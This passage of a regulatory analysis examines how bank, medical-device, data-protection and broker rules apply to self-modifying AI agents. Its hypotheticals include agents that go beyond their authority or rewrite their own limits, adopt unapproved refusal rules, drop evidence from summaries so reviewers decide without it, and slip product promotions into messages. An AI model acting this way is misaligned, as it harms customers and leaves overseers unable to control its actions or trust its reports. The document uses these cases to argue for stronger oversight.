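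None of the reported questions is about whether an agent can edit itself, but a bank with such an agent would struggle to answer some of them. If an examiner asks what prevents the agent from exceeding its authority, the bank might point to an instruction in the agent's prompt, which is a poor answer if the agent can rewrite the prompt.

Most US banks answer mainly to state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of them, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own framework, which is also advisory and contains questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

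### The European Union's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

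Under Article 3(23), a change made after launch is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The size of the change does not matter, so switching to a new model that performs just as well may not count. Adding one sentence to a credit-scoring agent's instructions so that it can also screen job applicants would be a substantial change.

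The Act also allows a system to keep learning in use without counting changes to the system and its performance as a substantial modification, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes. In the Act's preamble, learning means automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. This seems broad enough to include an agent that changes only its memory, not its weights.

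Suppose a bank's lending agent can write its own rules about proof of income, and it writes one that accepts bank statements instead of tax returns from self-employed applicants. The bank could have foreseen that the agent would write rules, but it probably did not describe this one. If a general statement such as "the agent may refine its evidence requirements" were enough, the exception would cover almost any change. A stricter reading would require the bank to list the kinds of evidence the agent may accept and the accuracy it must maintain for each group of applicants. The stricter reading fits better with the duty to explain how the system stays compliant, but no court has endorsed either reading because no lender has yet had to rely on the exception.

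Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A lending agent that learned from repayments would need some correction for the applicants it had refused, because it would have no repayment data on them.

Relatively few customer service uses are high-risk. The list in Annex III of the Act includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. It also includes decisions by or for public authorities on essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The list's wording doesn't cover card disputes or a private health insurer's handling of claims, although a refused claim can do a customer far more harm than a refused refund. A system with a listed use can still fall outside the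 high-risk category if it only does preparatory work or otherwise doesn't materially influence a decision, unless it profiles people.

For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. A new assessment therefore takes less time than an application to a regulator would, but its quality depends on how independently the firm reviews its own system. If the bank bought the agent and then substantially modified it, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. A bank that only switches on a learning function that the vendor designed and documented is presumably still a deployer. The bank is more likely to become the provider if it gives the agent new tools or lets it edit rules that the vendor had fixed.

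The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems in use before the relevant date mostly stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. This gives banks a reason to leave old lending systems alone, but an agent that rewrites itself could bring a bank under those rules without anyone there having decided to redesign it.

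### Approving future changes to medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new authorisation from the FDA. That requirement suited devices that changed every few years but not software that its makers can retrain every month. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance on how to write a plan, finalised for AI software in December 2024, is advisory, but an authorised plan is binding, and a manufacturer breaks the law if it makes a significant change outside the plan without a new authorisation.

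The FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts. The last column of the table shows what the bank might write for the dispute agent.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | A version for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that it can test | The agent may reword its questions, reorder its searches and add merchants to a list of known billing names |
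| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Replay 3,000 stored disputes, reject any edit that alters more than 30 outcomes compared with the last validated version, and keep the old text |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks | Faster answers, against the risk that a new question puts off customers with poor English |

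The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which first proposed the idea, illustrates the boundary with software that analyses intensive care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on new data to cut false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained version does that and the manufacturer followed its protocol, the change can go ahead. The manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it happens. That may be more useful to doctors than fewer false alarms, but it is a new claim about what the device does that the plan did not cover, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

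Under the plan, a person approves each kind of change once, with time to think, and a test checks each later instance. Banks' approval procedures tend to combine these two steps. The bank's risk officer would read only the drafted rules that fell outside the plan or failed the test, instead of all 30 a week. The harness edits that Akhtyamov proposed for lenders, with a fixed library of components and a gate, come close to this design.

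The arrangement would suit some of the dispute agent's learning. The bank can easily describe in advance changes such as rewording a question or searching the policy documents in a different order, and it can see from the replay whether outcomes changed. Changes to the refund criteria are much harder to cover. A plan that lets the agent "adjust the proof required for subscription disputes" lets it set the policy itself, and the risk officer who signs the plan cannot know whether the agent will ask for more proof or none. The bank could set numerical limits, such as letting the agent waive proof only for charges under $20. The agent would then be choosing among policies that the officer had already accepted.

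Another difference is that the bank's own policy partly determines whether a customer deserves a refund, whereas the manufacturer's preferences don't affect whether a patient became unstable. A plan for the dispute agent would therefore have to stop applying whenever the bank changed that policy, until staff had relabelled the stored disputes. Akhtyamov's gate needed the same relabelling.

Who approves the plan also matters. An FDA reviewer works for a public authority and can refuse. No US banking supervisor offers to authorise such plans, so the bank's own second line would have to approve them, under whatever commercial pressure it faces. SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework do not prevent banks from adopting the method, but banks would gain no legal protection from it. The EU's exception for predetermined changes is similar in design and does have legal effect, although for credit scoring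 the provider again approves its own plan.

### International standards, Singapore and Canada

The Financial Stability Board published a draft of 12 sound practices for AI in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The practices are advisory, because the Board cannot make law and relies on national authorities to apply its recommendations. The Board's risk-based triggers for human approval cover an agent's actions. Because agents change as they gain tools or prompts, a firm could also apply these triggers to the edits an agent makes to its own rules and notes. For example, it could require approval before the agent saves a rule that affects refunds, but not before it saves a note about a merchant's billing name.

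The Board dropped its draft advice on managing agents as "synthetic employees". Firms could have cited that advice as a reason to leave an agent's memory unreviewed, since no manager validates an employee again each time the employee learns something.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. MAS would expect firms to apply controls throughout an AI system's life, including testing before launch, monitoring afterwards and change management, in proportion to the risk. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but how well a firm observes them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. They therefore carry more weight than the current US guidance, since US regulators have promised not to criticise non-compliance with it as such.

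Canada's approach to scope is nearly the opposite of the United States'. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, issued Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods and requires only that the method process data to generate results, which need not be numbers. Under that definition the dispute agent is probably a model, and OSFI expects institutions to review modified models as well as new ones, in a depth that depends on the risk. The guideline is not legislation, but OSFI supervises institutions against it. A Canadian bank that did not review a rule its agent wrote would therefore have to explain why the rule was too minor to need review, which SR 26-2 does not require of a US bank.

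### The same edit under each text

The practical difference between these texts is easiest to see by applying them to the two self-written rules described earlier: the dispute agent's decision to stop asking for proof of cancellation and the lending agent's decision to accept bank statements. The answers for the advisory texts are judgements about what a supervisor would probably expect.

| Text | Status | Refund rule | Lending rule |
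|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Advisory, withdrawn in April 2026 | Review if the agent counted as a model and the change as material | Review likely, since credit decisions were a core use of models |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Advisory | Does not cover agents | Does not cover agents |
| OCC framework (2026) | Advisory, for examiners | Fresh assessment if the bank judges the change material | The same, with closer scrutiny because of the higher tier |
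| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 for these duties | No new assessment, because the use is not high-risk | New assessment if the rule affects compliance and the provider did not determine it in advance |
| FDA change plan | Binding once authorised | Applies only to medical devices | Applies only to medical devices |
| Financial Stability Board (2026) | Advisory | Approval if the firm sets a trigger for such edits | The same |
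| MAS proposal (2025) | Advisory | Change management in proportion to risk | The same, with stronger controls |
| OSFI E-23 | Supervisory expectation, from May 2027 | Review in proportion to risk | Deeper review |

A compliance officer who blocks the refund rule at a US bank therefore cannot cite a provision that forbids it. The objection has to rest on the bank's evidence about whether the agent treats customers correctly, and on the consumer protection laws that apply no matter who wrote the rule. From December 2027, an officer who blocks the lending rule in the EU will be able to cite Article 43(4), and the business unit will have to show that it described the change before the agent made it.

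## Who must answer for an automated decision, and what the customer is owed

A bank is accountable for its dispute agent's decisions, even if the agent wrote the rule behind a decision or a supplier built the agent. UK regulators have said this plainly, and the main US and EU laws on credit and personal data have the same effect because they place duties on the firm. Customers' rights after a refusal vary much more. A loan applicant usually has a legal right to reasons and, in Europe, to a human review, while a customer who wanted a $60 refund mostly relies on payment and complaint rules. Self-modification doesn't remove any of these duties, but it makes some of them hard to perform because they depend on knowing what the agent did on a particular day.

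### The firm's liability for its agent

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces UK consumer law. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), holds a business responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The comparison probably understates firms' liability. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who acted entirely outside the job, but the guidance includes no such exception for a bank whose agent went beyond its instructions.

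The CMA gives the example of an agent that decides refunds and sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy. It expects the shop to correct the agent's prompts or workflow quickly, and warns that a business which is slow to fix a known problem may break the law. But it also expects businesses to test an agent before deployment and to have an experienced person regularly review its refund decisions. A bank could meet both expectations by passing the affected cases to employees while it tests a correction. A compliance officer who left a faulty instruction running for a month would find it hard to defend the delay by saying that the review was still under way.

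Two documents from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom, are less directly relevant. In March 2026 the forum published a paper on the future of agentic AI. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, its position is that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. Under the paper, model suppliers share in monitoring and emergency controls, system builders adapt those controls to their setting, and deployers oversee the system in use. However, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, the paper states that readers should not take it as a sign of any member's policy.

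The other document, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), is a joint statement of 30 October 2026 that explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for customers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), it discusses who is responsible when such an agent goes wrong and how consumers can put things right. Responsibility is simpler to assign for a bank's own agent, because the bank chose it, configured it and benefits from it.

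For financial firms, the clearest statement on accountability is the FCA's guidance of November 2026. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates and what controls it needs. A bank with a self-modifying agent would have to show that it understands the agent as it runs now, not only the version it validated.

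### What contracts can and cannot move

A firm stays liable to its customers even when a supplier provides the agent, but it can try to recover the money from the supplier afterwards. If the dispute agent wrongly refuses 400 customers a $60 refund each, the bank owes them $24,000 and must also pay for the work of finding them. Whether the supplier shares that cost depends on the contract, and suppliers have been tightening their terms. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm also describes a US Senate bill, announced in October 2026, that would impose civil and criminal liability on companies that build or run agents. The bill covers agents that hack into systems, so it would not help a customer with a disputed charge.

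Mondaq reports that many large companies now ban their suppliers from using agentic AI at all, in clauses that are almost boilerplate. Such a clause would even stop a supplier from using an agent to schedule its own deliveries. A bank worried about self-modification could instead ask for a narrower clause that requires the supplier to give notice and get consent before letting the agent write, merge or delete rules that affect customers.

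The wording of such a clause matters because suppliers commonly keep a general right to update their service. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes a retailer that is willing to let an outside agent check order status but wants to assess separately a feature that requests refunds. The article recommends a contract that defines the initial deployment and sets a procedure for approving changes. That procedure works well for new features but less well for a shared memory like the one Tablan and colleagues tested, in which the supplier's automatic processes could merge two of the bank's rules into a broader third one. Neither company decides to make such a change, and a contract written around "features" and "updates" may not cover it.

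### A named person answers too

UK financial firms must also name the people who answer for each part of the business. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the regulators approve these people individually, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach. The regulator has to prove all of this, so a manager is not automatically at fault because an agent wrote a bad rule.

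Suppose the dispute agent writes a rule to refuse anyone who has disputed more than three charges in a year, and over two weeks it wrongly refuses 200 people. The head of card services is responsible for the agent. The case against her would depend on whether she knew it could write rules about refusals, who could have stopped it, how soon she heard that refusals had risen, and what she did next. If her staff had told her only that the agent "learns from feedback", and she never asked what that meant, she would find it hard to show she had taken reasonable steps.

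Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, expects most firms to divide responsibility for an agent among several executives, with the chief risk officer answering for whether the firm tested and controlled it. A rule the agent wrote itself could leave neither executive clearly responsible, since the risk officer approved an earlier version and the head of card services did not write the new one. Before the FCA's review of AI had reported, CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* suggested that firms might need to add technical governance to their statements of responsibilities. For a self-modifying agent, the most useful addition would be a line naming the person who decides what the agent may change.

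In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, a speech he gave while leading that review, Mills (2026) asked what "reasonable steps" look like when a model "updates weekly" or behaves differently as soon as new data arrive. In his final report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), published in July, Mills places AI systems on a five-level scale according to the role left to people, and judges how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each level.

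| Role left to people | What happens with a disputed charge | Mills's judgement of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An employee uses AI to search the refund policy | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | The employee and the AI work through the file together | Works effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a refusal and the employee decides | Works effectively, but may need real challenge of the AI's output |
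| Approver | The AI prepares the refusal and the employee authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI refuses and the employee watches the results | Meaningful human control is hard to prove |

Like the surveys' autonomy questions, this scale does not measure self-modification. Mills finds that the regime works at the third level, but if the agent rewrites its criteria every night, the employee may be challenging its recommendations on the basis of a policy the agent no longer applies. Elsewhere, Mills recognises that responsibility is harder to trace when models change over time, and that validation at a single point in time works poorly for models that drift. Mills recommends that the FCA keep clarifying how the regime applies and support more dynamic ways of checking models. None of the participating firms wanted the accountability model itself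 to change.

### What the FCA has told managers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance the regulator expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

The FCA has responded mainly by explaining its existing rules. Legal 500 reports that on 13 October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI and would first use its existing powers fully. Six days later the FCA published its observations of good and poor practice. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that these do not create new expectations. Senior managers must understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge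 its use in their area, though they need not be experts in its technical detail, and they should own its risks from the design stage. Compliance, risk and audit staff should have the expertise to challenge an AI system and the authority to intervene. The FCA also recommends that firms consider obtaining a contractual right to notice of a supplier's model updates.

Some of the poor practice would apply directly to an unreviewed agent. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI before settling who governed it. When a problem emerged, nobody had a clear route for escalating it or challenging a decision, and controls added afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on a person to catch bad outcomes. According to Mondaq,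 if people often intervene, the firm should consider whether to change the model or how it is used.

This goes some way towards what the committee wanted. A manager now knows that she can't plead technical ignorance and that signing off each case may not be enough. The observations these law firms describe do not cover how often to retest an agent that changes, or which changes she needs to hear about. The Paypers reports that the FCA thinks agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", which sounds closer to a standing set of tests and limits than to an annual validation.

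A manager can still work out a reasonable position from these materials. She could decide in writing what the agent may change, have a team outside her department design the tests, receive regular reports on new rules and refusal rates, and make sure somebody can stop the agent at any hour. A manager who did this for a self-modifying agent might be better placed than one who approved a fixed agent two years ago and has not looked at it since. But regulators judge whether a manager took reasonable steps after the harm has happened, and they consider the easier precautions she could have taken. An officer could read a week's new rules in a few hours, so a manager who chose not to have them read would need a good explanation.

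The FCA is also extending its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. Firms will have to decide whether it counts as a near miss when software blocks a bad rule. Reporting every rule that an admission gate rejects would make little sense, since there were hundreds in the tests by Tayebati and colleagues. It seems much more sensible to report a bad rule that passed the gate and reached customers before an employee noticed.

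### Reasons for a refusal under US law

US lenders have owed rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

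Self-modification strains this last requirement most, because up to 90 days can pass between the refusal notice and the written reasons. Suppose a lending agent refuses a self-employed applicant in March because she has one year of tax returns and one of its own rules requires two. In April the agent drops the rule. In May she asks for the reasons, and the bank has the current agent draft the reply. The reply may cite her income or debts instead, and the bank would then have broken Regulation B even if the refusal itself was lawful.

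The bank can avoid much of this by recording the reasons at the time of the decision and never regenerating them. However, the reason a language model gives for a decision is not necessarily what drove it. If the bank has kept the March version of the agent, it can test the explanation by resubmitting the application to that version with two years of returns and seeing whether the agent approves it. Otherwise, the bank must take the agent's explanation on trust.

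An agent with readable rules also has an advantage over an older credit-scoring model. A bank can take a reason such as "We require two years of tax returns and you supplied one" directly from the rule, and the applicant learns what to do next. But the lender must still be able to defend the rule. If the agent based it on three earlier applicants, a letter citing it may satisfy the duty to give reasons but also give the applicant evidence for a discrimination claim.

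The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these requirements to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it is not the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has relied much less on guidance since, so a lender should check the standing of either circular before citing it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it is in Regulation B and its commentary.

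The customer with the $60 charge has a separate right under the rules on credit card billing errors. If she writes to the bank within 60 days of the statement, the bank must investigate reasonably and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. If it concludes that the charge was correct, it must explain why in writing and send her copies of the evidence if she asks. An agent that taught itself to refuse any claim that lacks a cancellation email would come close to skipping the investigation.

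If a bank rejects a debit card customer's error claim, the customer can ask for the documents the bank relied on. The customer could plausibly argue that these include a rule in the agent's memory. The bank therefore has a good reason to have someone read each rule before the agent uses it, in case the text would be embarrassing to send to a customer.

### Human review and explanation in the European Union

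Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. A firm can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person still has the right to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A refused $60 refund is probably not significant enough, except perhaps for someone who needed the money for food or rent.

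Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 of the GDPR more demanding. The SCHUFA case of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency whose automated score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The agency argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning probably applies when one firm produces both the recommendation and the decision. If a bank's AI agent recommends refusing a loan and employees nearly always agree, the recommendation may count as the decision, and Article 22 would then apply even if an employee signed off on the refusal.

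The second ruling, in February 2025, arose when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

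The words "actually applied" are important for a self-modifying agent because an accurate description of how it works today would not satisfy the ruling if it worked differently on the day of the refusal. The bank also cannot tell the customer what a higher income would have changed unless it can still run the version that refused her.

The right to contest a decision raises the harder problem of which rules the reviewer should apply. Suppose the lending agent demanded two years of tax returns in March and one year in May, and an applicant refused under the March rule contests the decision in May. If the reviewer applies the March rule, he upholds a requirement that nobody at the bank approved and that the agent has since dropped. If he applies the May rule, she gets her loan, but other applicants refused for the same reason do not unless they also contest. It seems better for the reviewer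 to apply the policy that people at the bank have approved and treat the agent's rule as a possible mistake. If he finds that the rule was wrong, the bank should look for the other applicants it affected.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses such as lending from December 2027. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to competent, trained people, follow the provider's instructions, and tell individuals when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Each of these duties assumes that somebody knows what the system does, but a lending agent that modifies itself may start making errors that employees were not trained to spot.

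Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It will therefore matter most when a human actually makes the decision with help from a high-risk system, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover that case. A loan officer who relied on the agent's summary of an application would have to be able to explain what the agent contributed. Refunds are not on the Act's high-risk list, so none of these three articles helps the $60 customer.

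### The UK's looser starting point

The UK has moved away from the prohibition. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Firms may now make significant decisions automatically on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, and in judging this the firm must consider how far profiling contributed to the decision. A UK bank therefore doesn't have to show that automation was necessary before letting its agent refuse loans on its own, but it owes refused applicants much the same remedies as a German bank does.

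The old restrictions remain for decisions based even partly on special categories of data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. For these decisions, a firm generally needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary. An agent could break these restrictions without anyone intending it to. For example, the lending agent might notice that several applicants who mentioned a long illness later missed payments, and write a rule to ask such people for extra proof of income. Decisions that were lawful before the rule may then be unlawful. The rule could still pass a test that measures only accuracy, since the pattern may be real. The bank would need a separate check to reject any rule that refers to a special category of data or an obvious substitute for it.

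In the UK, the customer whose refund the bank refused has protection beyond the data protection rules. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's overall standard for dealing with retail customers, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers properly. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain a complex system in technical detail, but wants customers to understand when a firm uses AI, what the AI does, its limits, and what they can do if something goes wrong.

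A customer who is still unhappy can complain. The bank normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment and eight weeks to answer most others. After that, the customer can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so a bank can't win just by proving that its agent followed its rules. Its case will look worse if it can't explain where the rule came from. Cases can take months, so the bank may have to defend a rule that the agent has since deleted.

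### Rules in the US states

Several US states have added rules on automated decisions or on AI in insurance.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules on automated decision technology | Firms already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027 | Notice beforehand, a right to opt out or to appeal to a person, and access to information about how the firm used the technology |
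| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Passed in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Model bulletin of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) | Adopted in December 2023, and issued since by about half of the states | No new individual right, but the insurer must govern its AI under a written programme |
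| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | In force since January 2025 | A licensed clinician must make any denial based on medical necessity |

California's rules on automated decision technology count lending as a significant decision, but they will help few bank customers. The privacy statute behind them exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a person gives a bank when applying for a loan. Where the rules do apply, the notice to customers must describe the kinds of personal information that affect the technology's output. If an agent taught itself to consider a new kind, such as how quickly a customer answers messages, the notice would immediately become inaccurate.

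Colorado's first AI law would have required firms to guard against algorithmic discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems. Legislators postponed it once, then replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond. For a self-modifying agent, the new law's duty to explain an adverse decision raises the same problem as Regulation B, but over a shorter period, because the firm must explain the decision within 30 days instead of waiting for a request.

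The NAIC, which brings together the states' insurance regulators, reminds insurers in its bulletin that decisions made with AI must comply with the same insurance laws as any others, including those on unfair trade and claims practices. This also applies to systems bought from third parties. Insurers should test for errors, bias and model drift, and regulators may ask to see their programme during an examination. An insurer could fit a self-modifying claims agent into such a programme, but it would have to describe how it controls the changes the agent makes to itself. The bulletin defines model drift as a decline in performance as the data change around a model, which does not cover an agent that alters itself.

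Under California's law on medical necessity, health plans may use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The AI must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely only on data about groups. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have since passed laws with similar aims. Federal law largely prevents states from applying such rules to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover a large share of insured workers.

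This arrangement limits what a self-modifying agent can do wrong. If an agent can approve treatment but cannot refuse it, a bad rule may cost the insurer money but cannot by itself deprive a patient of care. A bank could do the same by letting its dispute agent learn freely when to pay small refunds, while requiring an employee to make every refusal.

The protection is incomplete, because the agent still prepares the file. It might learn that clinicians decide faster when a summary leaves out old test results, and start leaving them out. The clinician would still sign the refusals herself, as the law requires, but without seeing evidence that might have changed her mind. California law partly addresses this by requiring health plans to review their AI tools' performance and outcomes periodically. Practising clinicians must also help develop the criteria for medical necessity, and the plan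 must evaluate those criteria at least once a year. An agent that wrote its own criterion would violate the requirement to involve clinicians, but an agent that only changed how it summarises a file might not break any rule.

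## The records and audits a firm is expected to produce

A firm can explain, correct or defend a refusal only with the records it kept at the time. The most specific US description of what to store about generative AI comes from FINRA, whose rules bind brokers but not the hypothetical bank's card-services department. In its oversight report for 2026, which creates no new requirements, FINRA (2025) suggests that brokers continuously monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This may include logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. FINRA also suggests testing a model's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and keeping an inventory of vendors' software with version numbers.

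Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's report was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents. Agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them. They can take many steps, which can make an outcome hard to trace, and a badly designed reward can push them towards decisions that hurt investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and where to involve a person in the process.

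Tracking the model version is not enough for an agent that modifies itself. If a broker's agent rewrites its memory every night, the log shows the same model for months while the agent's criteria change daily. FINRA has some reason to look at this, since Ruppert's list of agents that firms are beginning to explore includes some that adapt business workflows within defined limits. FINRA's technology chief, Steve Randich, told a finance conference in New York that the regulator looks at whether firms update their models properly, and warned that "it's very easy to let the model get away from you" (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*).

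### The broker rules behind FINRA's suggestions

Two binding rules underlie the suggestions. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a broker to have written procedures for supervising its business and leaves the broker with final responsibility for supervision. A registered principal, meaning a licensed supervisor, must review customer correspondence under those procedures and leave written evidence of the review. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, apart from a documented exception for firms too small to avoid it. That ban applies to people, but it would be odd for a firm to let software supervise itself when it normally can't let staff do so. The firm must also amend its procedures promptly when its supervisory system changes. A broker that used a self-modifying agent to screen messages might therefore have to check whether each lasting change to the agent made the firm's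 written procedures inaccurate.

The other rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 on record-keeping, reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Most of it predates AI, but two provisions cover systems and instructions that change. A broker must keep its compliance and procedures manuals, with every revision, until three years after it stops using them. If a broker has changed the computer system that produced a report on unusual account activity, and can no longer reproduce the report in its original format, it must supply a record explaining each system change that affected the report.

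An agent's instructions and memory work much like a procedures manual because they determine how the firm handles a case. A rule the agent wrote for itself probably does not legally count as part of a manual. If it did, a memory system that merges and prunes its own entries, like the one Tablan and colleagues tested, would break the record-keeping rule unless it kept the old text.

Lawyers also disagree about whether prompts and outputs are records, and Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out both sides. A prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, which nobody would call a communication, and a question about a compliance procedure may not concern the firm's "business as such", the phrase that limits the rule. But the exchange looks like a conversation, passes through another company's systems, and may be the best evidence of how a decision was made. A federal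 court in Illinois has rejected one broker's argument that the "business as such" limit excused not keeping text messages about compliance. According to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), firms are in practice moving towards treating AI interactions as records. In July 2026, a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers assembled by a technology firm also warned firms not to wait for AI-specific retention rules (PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026)).

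A broker must keep the messages its AI agent exchanges with a customer, because they are communications. It is disputed whether the broker must also keep records of what the agent did between messages, including the documents it retrieved, its intermediate reasoning and the memory entries it relied on. These records are the more useful evidence, since a broker that kept only the messages could show an examiner that it refused a customer, but probably not why.

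FINRA currently requires a principal to approve a written message before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail customers within a 30-day period, unless the message makes no recommendation and promotes no product. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to let each firm decide which messages need approval based on risk, partly because AI produces them so fast. Firms would have to keep evidence that they followed their procedures. The comment period closed on 11 September.

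Under the current rule, self-modification could change which category a message falls into. Suppose a broker's service agent learns that customers complain less if it follows each refusal with an offer of a premium account. Messages that used to explain a decision now also promote a product. If the agent sends much the same offer to 26 customers in a month, the firm may have needed a principal's approval without realizing it.

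### Logs under the EU's AI Act

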